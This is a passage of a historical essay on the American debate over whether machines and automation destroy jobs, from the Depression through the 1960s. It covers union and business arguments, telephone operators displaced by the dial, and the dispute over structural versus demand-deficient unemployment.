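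Compton's distinction was fair, but people who repeated such arguments tended to give the reassuring half more prominence. The full title of the 2024 article about his essay ends "He's still right", although the article quotes both halves and questions his optimism. In the 1930s, the newspaper item *Show Only 21 Per Cent of Nation's Workers Employed on Farms* described a book from the National Industrial Conference Board, a business-supported research group, under the heading "Machines an Aid in Creating Jobs". Further down, the item explained that a machine doing ten men's work with one operator leaves nine men without jobs, which it called "hard on the individual".

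The same happened to Dugald Jackson, who headed electrical engineering at MIT and defended machinery in a 1933 article. When MIT Technology Review reprinted part of it in 2015 as *The End of Drudgery*, the editors introduced it as a call to embrace machinery's benefits. But the Afflictor blog post *The Only Civilized Cure Is To Prevent These Changes From Causing Destitution* took its title from his concern for displaced workers. According to the blog, Jackson wanted businesses to leave some machines unused to save jobs.

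The statistics behind the reassurance also had weaknesses. Jackson pointed out that between 1880 and 1930, the share of Americans aged ten and over in "gainful occupations" had never strayed more than six or seven percent from its average. But the census of that period counted people by their usual occupation, whether or not they were working. A laid-off glassblower who still called himself a glassblower was counted as having a gainful occupation, so the share could stay level even when unemployment was high. The Conference Board's comparison ended in 1929, just before the problem that worried its readers began.

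Information about displaced individuals was scarce but discouraging. In 1928 the economist Isador Lubin traced about 750 workers dismissed during the previous year and found that nearly half were still unemployed. Not all had lost their jobs to machines, but if so many dismissed workers were struggling in a prosperous year, the second half of Compton's statement deserved at least as much attention as the first.

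### What the unions wanted

Union leaders generally did not ask Congress to stop machines. When a congressman asked Green in 1930 whether he would suppress inventions, he answered "Certainly not". At the hearings, recorded in *Unemployment in the United States*, he said that labor wanted a share of the gains, and wanted government and society to help the men hurt most. The AFL also asked for a public employment service, with unions and employers on its advisory council. When another congressman suggested that companies delay new machines until displaced workers could find other jobs, Green replied that labor had not asked for that.

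Green's examples were less reliable than his requests. He said that one man once needed a whole day to make 40 light bulbs, that a new machine made 73,000 in 24 hours, and that each machine "threw 992 men out of work". At 40 bulbs a day each, it would have taken 1,825 men to match the machine, so the 992 must have come from another calculation. Neither 1,825 nor 992 measures jobs lost, because customers would not have bought 73,000 bulbs a day at the price of handmade ones. He made the same mistake when he said that 100 shoe machines took the place of 25,000 men.

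In *The Decline of American Capitalism* (1934), the Marxist writer Lewis Corey objected that people were pointing out that industry had absorbed workers in the past to deny that it was failing to absorb them now. He argued that displacement becomes permanent only if output grows too slowly and working hours don't fall to match the rise in productivity. Many union leaders chose shorter hours as their remedy.

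### The thirty-hour bill and the machine tax

In early 1933 Senator Hugo Black of Alabama sponsored a bill to bar from interstate commerce goods made by people working more than six hours a day or five days a week. If a factory cut its week from 40 hours to 30 and workers produced the same amount per hour, it would need a third more workers for the same output. But each worker's weekly pay would fall by a quarter unless the hourly wage rose by a third, and the bill set no minimum wage. The Senate passed the bill by 53 votes to 30 on April 6, 1933.

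Roosevelt's administration thought the bill was too rigid and worried that it set no minimum wage and might be unconstitutional. It offered the National Industrial Recovery Act instead, which became law in June 1933 and let each industry write its own code of hours and wages, often with a 40-hour week. The Supreme Court struck that system down in 1935. Congress then passed the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which set a national minimum wage and a standard week of 44 hours, falling to 40 by late 1940. Employers could still run longer weeks if they paid time and a half for the extra hours. According to the *Fortune* panel, some unions were still demanding a 30-hour week in 1939. The panel feared that this would cause shortages of skilled labor once business recovered.

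The campaign almost certainly did not defeat the thirty-hour week bill in 1933. The administration had replaced the bill before the NAM decided to take up public relations, and eight months before the scientists' symposium. Jewett had spoken against compulsory limits on technology in 1932, but the administration's main objections were about flexibility and wages. Supporters brought the bill back in 1935, when the campaign was well under way. The campaign may have contributed to that second failure, though by then employers had many other arguments against the bill.

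Proposals to tax machines made less progress. In 1940 Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming proposed taxing companies that employed relatively little labor for their output and rewarding those that employed more, an early version of later automation tax proposals. Congress did not adopt it. O'Mahoney chaired the Temporary National Economic Committee (TNEC), a joint body of legislators and officials that had been investigating the concentration of economic power since 1938. Philip Murray of the steelworkers' union told the committee in 1940 that automatic strip mills, similar to one Davis had watched start up in 1927, would displace about 85,000 men from the old hand mills.

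Roosevelt does not seem to have been reassured. He had sent the scientists a friendly message in 1934, but in January 1940 he told Congress that the country faced the task of "finding jobs faster than invention can take them away". Officials had taken up the unions' concern without adopting their strongest remedies. The campaign therefore probably did not prevent a machine tax by persuading the government that there was no problem.

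### Weak demand and the test that never came

Most of the unemployment of the 1930s was *demand-deficient unemployment*, which occurs when total spending is too low to employ everyone who wants work. Production collapsed along with employment after 1929, whereas output should have held up if machines had been the main cause of the job losses. The factories that made machine tools were also nearly idle. The economist Meredith Givens, an adviser to Hoover's statistics committee, estimated that mechanization might explain 10 to 15 percent of joblessness at most. The rest, he said in a passage from Bix's book reproduced by Econlib, came from "idle machines rather than the busy machines". *Fortune*'s panel put unemployment in 1939 at about ten million, so if Givens's share still held, machines would have accounted for 1 to 1.5 million of the unemployed.

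The share was much higher in particular trades. At least 56,000 cigar-making jobs disappeared between 1921 and 1935, as machines spread and people smoked fewer cigars. One cotton planter bought tractors and cultivators and got rid of 130 of his 160 sharecropping families. The *Fortune* panel used the term *structural unemployment* for job losses caused by technological and other changes in particular industries. The term now usually means unemployment among people whose skills or locations do not match the available jobs. The panel expected workers displaced by these industry changes to find work elsewhere eventually, but more than half of the unemployed had already been out of work for over a year on average.

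Federal researchers tried to measure how productivity and demand together affected employment. From 1935, the National Research Project of the Works Progress Administration (WPA), the New Deal's public jobs agency, studied changes in output per worker across many industries. Its director, David Weintraub, estimated in 1937 that national output would have to rise 20 percent above its 1929 level to bring unemployment back to its 1929 level. For example, if output per worker had grown by 10 percent and the number of people wanting work by 9 percent, employing the same share of them would take 1.10 × 1.09, or about 1.20, times the old output. Machines could therefore make the slump harder to escape even if they had not caused it. *Technology and Livelihood* (Van Kleeck, 1944) describes the same pattern in the recovery of 1933–1937, when employment rose but lagged behind production.

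His chapter appeared in a large federal report of 1937, *Technological Trends and National Policy*, whose summary acknowledged that inventions create jobs as well as taking them away. According to the *Fortune* panel's summary of the TNEC's evidence, less than half of one percent of corporations held 62 percent of all corporate assets. The committee thought that practices that weakened competition were widespread, though the panel's members disagreed about how common they were. Where companies could keep their prices up, this was another obstacle to the process Compton described, in which lower costs led to larger markets.

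War orders then ended the labor surplus, which neither the scientists nor the unions had managed to do. Factories hired, the armed forces took in millions of young men, and within a few years there was a labor shortage. This refuted Scott's forecast of permanent unemployment, since American industry had more and better machines in 1943 than in 1932 and still needed all the workers it could find. It did not confirm that science makes jobs, because the government was buying the output and had drafted much of the workforce. A fair test of either claim would have required steady demand while the machines spread, and demand was not steady in the 1930s.

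The argument faded anyway. Bix writes that labor-saving machines, which had seemed a threat in the Depression, "came to represent a virtue" in a time of global crisis. But van Kleeck found in 1944 that many people worried about what would happen to their jobs when war orders stopped.

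## American business on automation in the 1950s, and the telephone operator example

The mass unemployment that many Americans feared in 1944 did not return with peace, and the argument about machines subsided for several years. When it resumed, people had a new word, "automation". Ford Motor Company set up an Automation Department in April 1947, and a Ford executive, D. S. Harder, used the word to mean the automatic handling of parts between one machine and the next. Machines already cut the metal, but workers still loaded, turned and moved it. In an early Ford example, engine parts with one heavy end slid down a slotted trough and always dropped out heavy end down, so nobody had to turn them by hand.

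Others soon used the word "automation" more broadly. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Impact of Automation*, a 1960 collection of articles, the economist Edgar Weinberg listed four kinds of technology that the word covered by 1955: automatic machines, equipment that carries work between them, automatic control systems, and electronic computers. Many of the control systems relied on feedback, in which a sensor measures the result and the machine corrects itself, as a furnace with a thermostat does.

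The definition affected the argument about jobs, because if automation was only mechanization under another name, people could expect it to turn out as mechanization had. Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, took this view in a February 1955 speech, which the free-market Foundation for Economic Education printed as *More Machines Mean More Jobs* (1955). He called automation "evolution—not revolution" and traced it to a 1784 flour mill that moved grain automatically. He also cited a poll of more than a thousand factory workers, who favored more "new and improved machines" by about three to one but opposed more "automation" by three to two. Fairless concluded that the word alone had frightened them. But they might also have answered this way because they welcomed machines that helped them and disliked machines that replaced them.

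### What the manufacturers told the public

In November 1954 the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), which had defended free enterprise in general during the 1930s, issued *Calling All Jobs* (1955), a pamphlet about machines in particular. It was cheerful and full of jokes. "Machines do destroy jobs," the NAM conceded, but it compared the process to the Hydra, which grows two heads for each one it loses. By 1930, for example, the country had gained 887,000 chauffeurs (which in the census meant commercial drivers of cars and trucks) and lost 309,000 teamsters and draymen, who drove horses, for a net gain of 578,000 jobs. These counts cannot show how many of the horse drivers learned to drive trucks.

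In its broadest claim, the NAM wrote that between 1850 and 1953 the American population grew sevenfold, the number of workers ninefold and output about 25-fold, while the share of work done by machines rose from 6 to 94 percent. It concluded that jobs multiply faster than both population and machines. The figures support only the comparison with population, since they imply that mechanized output grew almost 400-fold.

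The NAM also cited Philip Murray, the late president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of industrial unions. Murray had said in 1951 that he did not know of "a single, solitary instance" in which a great technological gain had thrown people out of work. Yet in 1940 he had told Congress that strip mills would displace about 85,000 steelworkers. A decade of high employment had evidently changed his view.

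The NAM promised lower prices, shorter hours and a higher standard of living, and said that "just going along for the ride" would be "the biggest thrill on earth". It acknowledged that industry had to reallocate workers "to dry up temporary pools of unemployment", and said that businesses should give money to schools because automated plants would need more skilled people. But it set out no plan for supporting workers while they looked for other jobs.

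Television gave the NAM a much larger audience. According to Hagley's *Industry on Parade* (2018), the association's weekly fifteen-minute program of that name began in October 1950 and was on more than 270 American stations by 1956. Episodes usually had three or four short films about factories and products, along with announcements praising capitalism. The NAM wanted to show "the marvels of our industrial techniques" and how they raised living standards. Viewers saw machines at work and employers looking after their staff, in a news-like format. Most of the series made no argument about automation and jobs.

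Businesses needed a separate way to reassure the public about computers, because newspapers called them "electronic brains". The National Association of Manufacturers took its reply from the journalist Leonard Engel, who had written that calculating machines were no more brains than "a drop-forge is a fist". The association also described a milling machine at MIT that took its instructions from punched tape, and quoted an engineer who said the designers had merely moved the information from a blueprint to the tape. Computer makers used much the same argument. IBM, which dominated the market by the late 1950s, had its salesmen tell customers that a computer could do only what people told it to do, even while IBM researchers were writing programs that learned to play checkers.

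This may have calmed people who imagined machines taking over, but it was little comfort to a clerk or machine operator whose job consisted of following instructions. The NAM's pamphlet even quoted the engineer Vannevar Bush as saying that wherever thought runs "along accepted grooves", there is an opportunity for the machine.

### The hearings of 1955

The best-known critic of the business view was Walter Reuther, who led the United Auto Workers and, after Murray's death, the CIO. In February 1955, according to Time's *Automation*, he told Congress's Joint Committee on the Economic Report about an engine-block line where 41 workers did what had once taken 117. He warned that without government planning, the country could drift into mass unemployment and "catastrophic depression". In his speech the next day, Fairless called such fears "just plain silly".

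The committee asked one of its subcommittees to investigate. Over nine days in October 1955, the subcommittee heard from 14 industrialists, six union leaders, three government officials and three academics. Weinberg summarized their testimony for the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Marshall Munce, a company vice president, spoke for the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM). He accepted that there would be some "reallocation of job opportunities", but said that about 2 percent of factory workers quit each month, so employers could shrink their workforces by not replacing them. He asked Congress to cut corporate and personal taxes gradually so companies could raise capital for new machines. He also asked it to avoid "unwise and unnecessary efforts" to hold back automation.

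Attrition can eliminate many jobs without layoffs, but it is slow. At 2 percent a month, a department of 117 people would take more than four years to shrink to Reuther's 41. A large company could move some of the others to different departments in the meantime, while a small one might have nowhere to put them. People also quit less often when jobs are scarce, so attrition works worst in a slump, when displaced workers most need it. Even when no current employees lose their jobs, attrition leaves fewer openings for people looking for their first job.

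Clifton Phalen, the president of Michigan Bell, had a more detailed plan. When his company decided to convert an exchange to dial, it set the date three years ahead and told the operators. From then on it filled vacancies only with temporary staff, and it retrained or transferred the operators whose work would disappear. As a result, he said, "few, if any, regular employees" had to be laid off. That statement left out the temporary staff, who also lost their work when the exchange converted. Still, three years was far more warning than most workers got. A July 1957 article in the Bureau's collection reported that collective agreements that required advance notice of dismissal often set it at only two days to two weeks.

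Labor Secretary James Mitchell agreed with business about the size of the problem. He saw "no reason to believe" that automation would bring "overwhelming problems of readjustment", and pointed out that manufacturing productivity had grown by only 3.1 to 3.6 percent a year between 1947 and 1953. He was more worried about a shortage of skilled workers. He wanted better training, advance planning by employers and more effective public employment offices. He also said the country could not tolerate discrimination in the use of anyone's skills.

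Neither Reuther nor any other union witness asked Congress to stop or slow automation. Reuther argued that output per hour might soon rise by 5 or 6 percent a year, which would displace more than three million workers annually if the economy failed to expand. He asked for a four-day, 32-hour week, earlier retirement, retraining at the companies' expense, better unemployment benefits, a federal minimum wage of $1.25 and aid to distressed towns. He also wanted the joint committee to keep studying automation. Under his proposals, workers would receive their share of the gains partly as free time and partly as purchasing power, which would help sell the extra goods.

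His productivity forecast was too high. Output per hour in the American economy grew at roughly 3 percent a year over the next ten years, close to Mitchell's figures for manufacturing. Joseph Beirne of the Communications Workers predicted that the Bell System, the AT&T group of telephone companies, would employ 100,000 to 115,000 fewer people by 1965. This was also wrong, because telephone service grew faster than he had assumed. Bell's workforce did shrink in the late 1950s, but by 1965 it was about as large as when he testified.

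Edwin Nourse, who had been President Truman's chief economic adviser, made a better forecast. He suspected that factories could already produce more than customers would be able to buy in 1956 and 1957. A recession began in August 1957.

### What the subcommittee concluded

The Joint Committee on the Economic Report published the subcommittee's report, *Automation and Technological Change*, in November 1955. The subcommittee accepted much of the unions' account. It rejected the idea that automation was "nothing more than an extension of mechanization", and wrote that a middle-aged worker whose skills a machine made obsolete had "every right to expect" help from industry, his union and society. It expected many new jobs in services, such as television repair, but warned against assuming that new industries would employ everyone displaced from old ones, since new industries tended to be highly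 automated from the start. It also named places that were already in trouble, such as Altoona, Pennsylvania, where persistent unemployment was partly due to the railroads' switch to diesel engines.

On policy, they came closer to the business side. Their most important recommendation was that everyone help keep the economy healthy, so that displaced workers could find other jobs. They saw no need for "specific broad-gage economic legislation", because Congress had already passed the Employment Act of 1946, which made the government responsible for promoting high employment. They told companies to treat retraining and other human costs as charges against the savings from automation, but did not propose requiring it. They were most disturbed by the shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers, particularly since the Soviet Union was training more of them.

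The report suggests that the NAM's campaign did not produce this outcome. The unions had made their case at length, and the report gave prosperity and existing law as the reasons for waiting. It also stated when those reasons would stop applying. According to the report, a significant recession could "greatly magnify the adjustment pains", and the whole assessment would need revision if automation turned out to reduce the chances of new workers.

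Businesses used the hearings in their own publicity. In November 1955 the cover of General Electric's company magazine, *The Monogram* (1955), advertised testimony by the company's president, Ralph Cordiner, as "The What, Why, and How of Automation". Cordiner had told the subcommittee that computer-related technologies might become a major source of new jobs in the 1960s and 1970s, and they did.

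### Fairless's figures

Telephone operators were the campaign's best example. The NAM wrote in its pamphlet that dial telephones were "going in all over the country" and that there were more operators than ever. Fairless cited census figures, saying that the number of operators rose by 159,000, or 79 percent, between 1940 and 1950, "and still the Telephone Company keeps on advertising for more!"

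Fairless may have got the example from the NAM. His speech and the pamphlet also both mention an inventor drowned in Danzig for building a loom, the flour mill of 1784, the player piano, and a remark by Senator Joseph O'Mahoney blaming unemployment on science and invention. Fairless noted that the man who made the remark was still in the Senate. O'Mahoney, who had proposed taxing companies that employed little labor, was by then on the subcommittee that held the October hearings.

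Fairless's figure was accurate. It implies about 201,000 operators in 1940 and 360,000 in 1950. The table below lists these numbers with rounded operator counts for other years and the number of telephones in the country.

| Year | Operators | Telephones (millions) | Operators per 1,000 telephones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 190,000 | 13.3 | 14.3 |
| 1930 | 249,000 | 20.1 | 12.4 |
| 1940 | 201,000 | 21.9 | 9.2 |
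| 1950 | 360,000 | 43.0 | 8.4 |
| 1970 | 420,000 | 120.2 | 3.5 |

By starting in 1940, Fairless left out the 1930s, when the number of operators fell by about a fifth. From 1930 to 1950, the number rose by 45 percent. The fall in the 1930s was partly due to the 1940 census, which no longer counted unemployed operators, and partly to the Depression, which kept many households from having a telephone. But there were more telephones in 1940 than in 1930, so the companies were also using fewer operators per telephone.

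The last column shows the dial's effect. During the 1940s the number of telephones nearly doubled (a factor of 1.96), while the number of operators per telephone fell by 9 percent (a factor of 0.91). Multiplying the two gives 1.79, which matches Fairless's 79 percent increase in operators. The number of operators rose because telephone use grew faster than the dial saved labor, and that saving was unusually slow in the 1940s. AT&T's factories switched to military equipment during the war, which delayed the conversion to dial, and most long-distance calls still needed an operator. At the 1920 ratio of operators to telephones, the country would have needed about 615,000 operators in 1950, although fewer people would have had a telephone at the cost of manual service.

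Even so, Fairless's example held beyond the two dates he compared. The number of operators stayed high through the 1950s and was higher still in 1970, partly because the census also counted women who ran the switchboards of hotels, offices and hospitals. It fell later, once customers could dial most long-distance calls themselves and offices had automatic switchboards. By the early 2020s, fewer than 100,000 operators of any kind remained. A young woman who became an operator in 1955 because of his speech could have kept the job for fifteen or twenty years, though probably not until she retired.

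His figures for the whole economy depended more on their dates. Between 1939 and 1953, he said, the population grew by 22 percent and the number of jobs by 35 percent, "chiefly because of mechanization". Jobs per head therefore rose by about 11 percent. But unemployment fell from about 17 percent of the labor force in 1939 to 3 percent in 1953, so the share with work rose from 83 to 97 percent, an increase of 17 percent. The end of the Depression is more than enough to explain the gain in jobs per head. His figures also stopped just before the recession of 1954, when factory employment fell by more than a million.

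Fairless acknowledged that some people lost out. "Dislocations do occur," he said, and he named farming, coal mining and oil refining. He asked where these men were to go, but answered with the national totals.

### What happened in cities that switched to dial

National totals cannot show how dial telephones affected the operators they replaced, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared cities that AT&T converted to dial at different times.

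The comparison was possible because AT&T automated slowly. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but the company began to adopt it only in the late 1910s, when operators were a very large part of its staff. Feigenbaum and Gross explain the delay in an earlier paper, *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2022). Operators' work was tied to nearly everything else the company did, so AT&T had to reorganize much of its business around the machines, which at first were profitable only in larger markets. By 1940 more than 60 percent of its network used dial, but many cities still had manual exchanges.

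The economists matched individual census records, which list people's ages and occupations, to the date each city switched to dial telephones. They compared how young women's jobs changed after a city switched with how they changed in cities that had not yet switched. A nationwide slump affects both groups, so its effect should largely cancel out. The method assumes that jobs in both groups of cities would have changed in similar ways without the dial.

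In *Adjusting to Automation*, a Broadstreet blog article on an earlier version of the study, Feigenbaum reports that the number of young women working as operators dropped immediately by 50 to 80 percent after a city converted and did not recover. Switchboard operator had been one of the most common first jobs for young women, especially white women born in the United States, and the conversion abruptly removed about 2 percent of all employment in this group.

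Yet the next generation was no less likely to have a job. Women who came of working age after the conversion became typists and secretaries, jobs that needed similar skills and paid about the same, or took lower-paid work in restaurants and beauty parlors. Those in their twenties tended to get the office jobs, while those aged 16 to 18 more often took the lower-paid service work. Some of the growth was in new categories of work, like the new job titles discussed earlier.

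These women were starting out and could choose among the jobs that were growing. The local economy also had to replace only about one job in fifty, and most conversions to dial did not coincide with a slump. Young women in cities that converted during the Great Depression fared much worse than those in cities that converted before or after it. This supports the subcommittee's view that displaced workers need a healthy economy, but it also shows that relying on one is risky, because AT&T did not schedule its conversions around the business cycle.

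The results were worse for incumbent operators. Many changed their surnames when they married, which makes them hard to follow from one census to the next, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees compiled by genealogists to link their records. They compared operators in cities that converted with operators in cities that did not. In each city, they measured the operators against other working women of the same age and similar background in the same neighborhood, so that a weak local job market would not look like an effect of the dial.

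Ten years later, operators whose exchanges had switched to dial were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Feigenbaum cautions that many women left paid work anyway when they married or had children, which limits the size of these effects. But operating was one of the few jobs open to women that could become a career, and the loss was probably greatest for those who had wanted one.

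The employers' promises held up poorly. AT&T spoke publicly of retraining its operators, but the study found that very few of them later held other telephone jobs, and few worked as operators for hotels, department stores or office buildings. Newspapers pointed to marriage instead. When Indianapolis switched to dial service in 1925, the *Indianapolis Star* reported under the headline "Cupid Beats Out Old Man Hunger" that 25 of the 250 operators would soon be married. The economists found no sign that displaced operators married or had children at a higher rate than other women. The study covers conversions up to 1940, so it does not test the more careful plan that Phalen described in 1955.

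### How both accounts can be true

Suppose two towns have 100 operators each. One switches to dial and keeps 35 of them. The other keeps its manual exchange and hires another 100 to serve new customers. The total rises from 200 to 235, so it is true that the number of operators grew by more than 17 percent while the dial was spreading, even though 65 women lost their jobs. Few of them are likely to move to the other town, where the company can hire local 18-year-olds.

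Jobs created years later, like jobs created far away, may not go to the people who lost the old ones. The 1950 census counted jobs, but a woman whose exchange switched to dial in 1930 did not necessarily have one, however many operators the company hired after the war. Nobody in the 1955 debate had traced what happened to such women. Economists later faced a similar problem with bank tellers, whose numbers grew for years after cash machines appeared.

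Fairless's claim about the total number of operators would have been fair if he had used it only to answer Reuther's warning of mass unemployment. But he introduced the example by asking whether the dial had "thrown thousands of telephone operators out of work", which it had in many cities, and answered with the change in the total.

### What Congress did before 1961

The union leaders got some of what they wanted. From 1956, women could draw reduced Social Security pensions at 62 instead of waiting until 65. In 1958, during the recession that followed Nourse's warning, Congress lent money to states to extend unemployment benefits. That year Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans, science teaching and the training of technicians. This law came closest to addressing the subcommittee's greatest concern, but Congress passed it mainly for defense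 reasons, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite.

Reuther's larger proposals made no progress. The standard week stayed at 40 hours and the federal minimum wage at $1.00. Congress did not create a national retraining program for displaced workers, and no federal law required private employers to warn them. In a January 1959 address in the Bureau's collection, a speaker at a union conference restated labor's position that unions did not oppose new technology but did not intend "to ignore the short run just because everyone may be better off" later.

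Aid to distressed areas came closest to becoming law. Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois, who had chaired the joint committee in 1955, sponsored bills to help places with lasting unemployment, whatever its cause. Congress passed one in 1958 and another in 1960, and President Eisenhower vetoed both. He proposed a smaller program himself, but objected to the bills' cost, to the weakening of local responsibility, and to giving money to areas whose difficulties were only temporary. The last objection resembles the NAM's "temporary pools of unemployment", but Eisenhower had long resisted new federal spending, and his reasons contain no evidence that the campaign about automation influenced him. The bills therefore don't count as a *foreclosed policy*.

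The joint committee kept its promise to go on studying automation. It held further hearings in 1956 and 1957, and in 1960 one of its subcommittees published a volume of papers, *New Views on Automation*. The review led to no legislation that year. In November 1960, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics issued its collection, officials in Mitchell's own department wrote in the preface that new technology "creates social and economic problems such as labor displacement and obsolescence of skills". The country was in another recession by then, and just over 6 percent of the labor force was out of work.

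## The US government and automation, 1961–1966

John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, during the recession that had begun the previous spring. Unemployment rose from 5.0 percent in June 1959 to 7.1 percent in May 1961. "The Automation Jobless", a February 1961 *Time* article quoted by Conversable Economist, conceded that no one had yet separated the jobs lost to machines from those lost to the recession. It added that many labor experts put much of the blame on automation.

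In May 1961 Kennedy signed a bill to aid distressed areas, similar to the ones Eisenhower had vetoed. Later that month, in the speech where he proposed sending a man to the moon, he asked Congress for a four-year program to retrain "several hundred thousand workers" whose skills automation and industrial change had made obsolete.

Kennedy expressed the most alarm in public at a press conference in February 1962, when he called maintaining full employment while automation was replacing men "the major domestic challenge, really, of the sixties." He said the country needed 25,000 new jobs a week for ten years, for people displaced by machines and people entering the labor market. That comes to 13 million jobs, but his advisers expected the labor force to grow by that many people in ten years. His figure therefore left no jobs for the displaced, although the reporter who asked had put them at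 1.8 million a year. In the same answer, Kennedy said that a growing economy could absorb them.

### The advisory committee and the retraining law

In February 1961 Kennedy appointed an Advisory Committee on Labor-Management Policy and asked it to study automation, among other subjects. The committee had seven union leaders, seven business executives, five members from outside both groups, and the secretaries of labor and commerce. Its members included Henry Ford II and Walter Reuther, who represented Ford's workers. The committee's first report came out in January 1962 and appears in full in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964).

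The members called automation essential to the country's welfare and defense, and rejected "the too common assumption that continuing unemployment is an inherent cost of automation". But they wrote that the eventual creation of new work was "no comfort or help to the displaced individual" who could not find any. They could not say how much of the unemployment was due to automation, because the available data did not separate its effects from those of the recession, foreign competition and a fast-growing labor force.

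The committee made eleven recommendations. It called for faster economic growth, better schools and an end to discrimination in hiring. It said employers should warn workers well ahead and time the changes so that normal turnover could absorb the lost jobs. It wanted public money to support displaced workers while they retrained and to help them move to places with work, and it wanted the federal government to set minimum standards for unemployment benefits. It mentioned tax cuts only as something to consider if the economy left an "intolerable manpower surplus".

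The members disagreed about working hours. Most thought that, for the time being, full employment mattered more than a shorter week. Five union leaders, including Reuther and AFL-CIO president George Meany, added that if unemployment did not fall substantially soon, "we will have to resort to a general shortening of the work period".

Two members dissented from the whole report. Arthur Burns, who had been Eisenhower's chief economic adviser, knew of no evidence that technology was a major cause of recent unemployment, and he deplored anything that added to "greatly exaggerated fears". He also warned that quickly adopting all the proposed benefits would make some people slower to accept new jobs and could permanently raise unemployment. Ford wrote that displaced workers had generally "moved rapidly into other employment, ultimately to better paying jobs", but the later study of telephone operators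 found the opposite for many of them. Ford made a stronger point when he objected that retraining helps people find jobs without creating any. His remedy was to keep wages from rising faster than productivity.

Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in March 1962, two months after the committee's report. It paid for courses and gave unemployed trainees a weekly allowance for up to a year. The report supported the law, but Kennedy had proposed retraining before the report came out. The act created the national retraining program that Reuther had failed to get in 1955, and alarm about automation was one of the main arguments for it. As experienced workers found jobs again, the program increasingly served young people and those with little schooling.

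### Structural unemployment or weak demand

Economists disagreed about whether unemployment was mainly structural, meaning that people lacked the skills for the available jobs, or demand-deficient, meaning that total spending was too low. If the problem was skills, the government should train people, but if it was spending, training would only change who was out of work. Federal Reserve chairman William McChesney Martin argued in 1961 that much of the unemployment was structural and that extra spending would mostly raise prices. The Council of Economic Advisers, the president's economists, wanted a large tax cut and had to answer his argument.

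Charles Killingsworth, a professor of labor relations at Michigan State University, made the best-known case that unemployment was structural. Killingsworth (1979), in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks*, recalls arguing that technology and other changes had "twisted" the demand for labor. Farms needed far fewer people, while schools, hospitals and research laboratories needed many more, so demand fell for workers with little education and rose for those with a lot. He argued that the labor force was adapting too slowly, and pointed out that unemployment had risen among less-educated workers while it was falling among the better educated. He predicted that a tax cut would create many jobs for skilled people, who already had work, and that the resulting shortages would push up prices before unemployment fell to 4 percent.

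Walter Heller, the Council's chairman, answered the argument that unemployment was structural in his *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower* (October 1963). The Council accepted that technology displaced people but saw no evidence that structural unemployment had grown since the war. It blamed unemployment on "fiscal drag". As incomes recovered after a recession, tax revenue rose faster than government spending, which took purchasing power out of the economy and stopped the recovery before it reached full employment. The Council predicted that a tax cut would reduce unemployment to 4 percent and that the groups and places with the most unemployment would benefit most. If particular skills became scarce, it said, market forces would moderate the shortages, "as they have always done in the past".

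The Council did not oppose training but said it could have little effect until demand recovered. According to Killingsworth, the Council was seeking a tax cut of about $13 billion, about 100 times the roughly $130 million then available under the retraining law.

Lyndon Johnson, who had become president after Kennedy's assassination, wrote in his *Annual Message to the Congress* (January 1964) that unemployment of 5.5 percent cast "a long shadow" over the country's pride in its growth. He signed the tax cut in February.

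By April 1965 the Council thought it had won the debate over structural unemployment. At a hearing recorded in the U.S. Congress's *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965), Council member Otto Eckstein said the day had passed "when we really have to defend ourselves against the structural argument". He still saw real structural problems, above all discrimination and the large number of young people looking for first jobs.

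Supporters of the tax cut often pointed to the Second World War, when heavy spending had put nearly everyone to work. Killingsworth replied that wartime shipyards and aircraft factories could break skilled jobs into simple ones because their output had grown ten or twenty times. He argued that employers would not redesign jobs for a 10 percent rise in sales.

The panel's union economist, Nat Weinberg of the United Auto Workers, sided with the Council on this question. He said that the country was using training "as an excuse for not having a full employment policy", and that without more demand, retraining might merely turn unskilled unemployed people into semiskilled ones. Garth Mangum, who ran the staff of the new national commission on automation, took a middle position. He thought that spending alone could employ everyone who wanted a job, but only with more inflation than Americans would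 tolerate, so training and special job programs were needed to get unemployment really low.

### Unemployment after the tax cut

Unemployment fell from 5.4 percent when Congress cut taxes to about 5 percent at the end of 1964 and 4.1 percent at the end of 1965. Consumer prices rose by less than 2 percent in 1965, so the bottlenecks Killingsworth expected had not yet caused much inflation. As the Council had predicted, people with the least education gained the most. During 1965 unemployment dropped from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among workers with no more than eight years of schooling, from 4.8 to 4.1 percent among those who had stopped after high school, and from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates.

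By 1969 unemployment had fallen to 3.3 percent, and many economists thought the question was settled. In his 1979 article, Killingsworth objected that they were crediting the tax cut with everything that had happened since. He estimated the other causes as follows.

| Cause | Contribution to the fall by 1969 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Military service and extra college enrollment during the Vietnam War | 0.9 |
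| Counting people in government job programs as employed | 0.5 |
| Changes in the definition of unemployment in 1967 | 0.2 |
| The tax cut and everything else | 0.5 |
| Total fall, from 5.4 to 3.3 percent | 2.1 |

On these figures, unemployment would otherwise have stayed at about 4.9 percent, and the Council could not have met its target. But most of these causes came too late to explain the first two years. The large troop buildup in Vietnam began only in mid-1965, the job programs were new, and the 1967 definitions did not exist yet. Unemployment was already close to 4 percent by then. Killingsworth's estimates are more useful for explaining the further fall to 3.3 percent.

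He also reported that about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defense industries. This weakens the case for tax cuts but supports the wider claim that enough spending, whatever its source, can employ manual workers.

Killingsworth also objected in the 1960s that the official unemployment rate left out people who had stopped looking for work. If 8 of the 100 men in a town's labor force are unemployed, the rate is 8 percent. If 3 of the 8 stop looking, the rate falls to 5 out of 97, or about 5.2 percent, although nobody has found a job. Killingsworth believed that many poorly educated men had left the labor force in this way. In 1979 he pointed out that employment of less-educated men fell between 1965 and 1969, despite the war boom.

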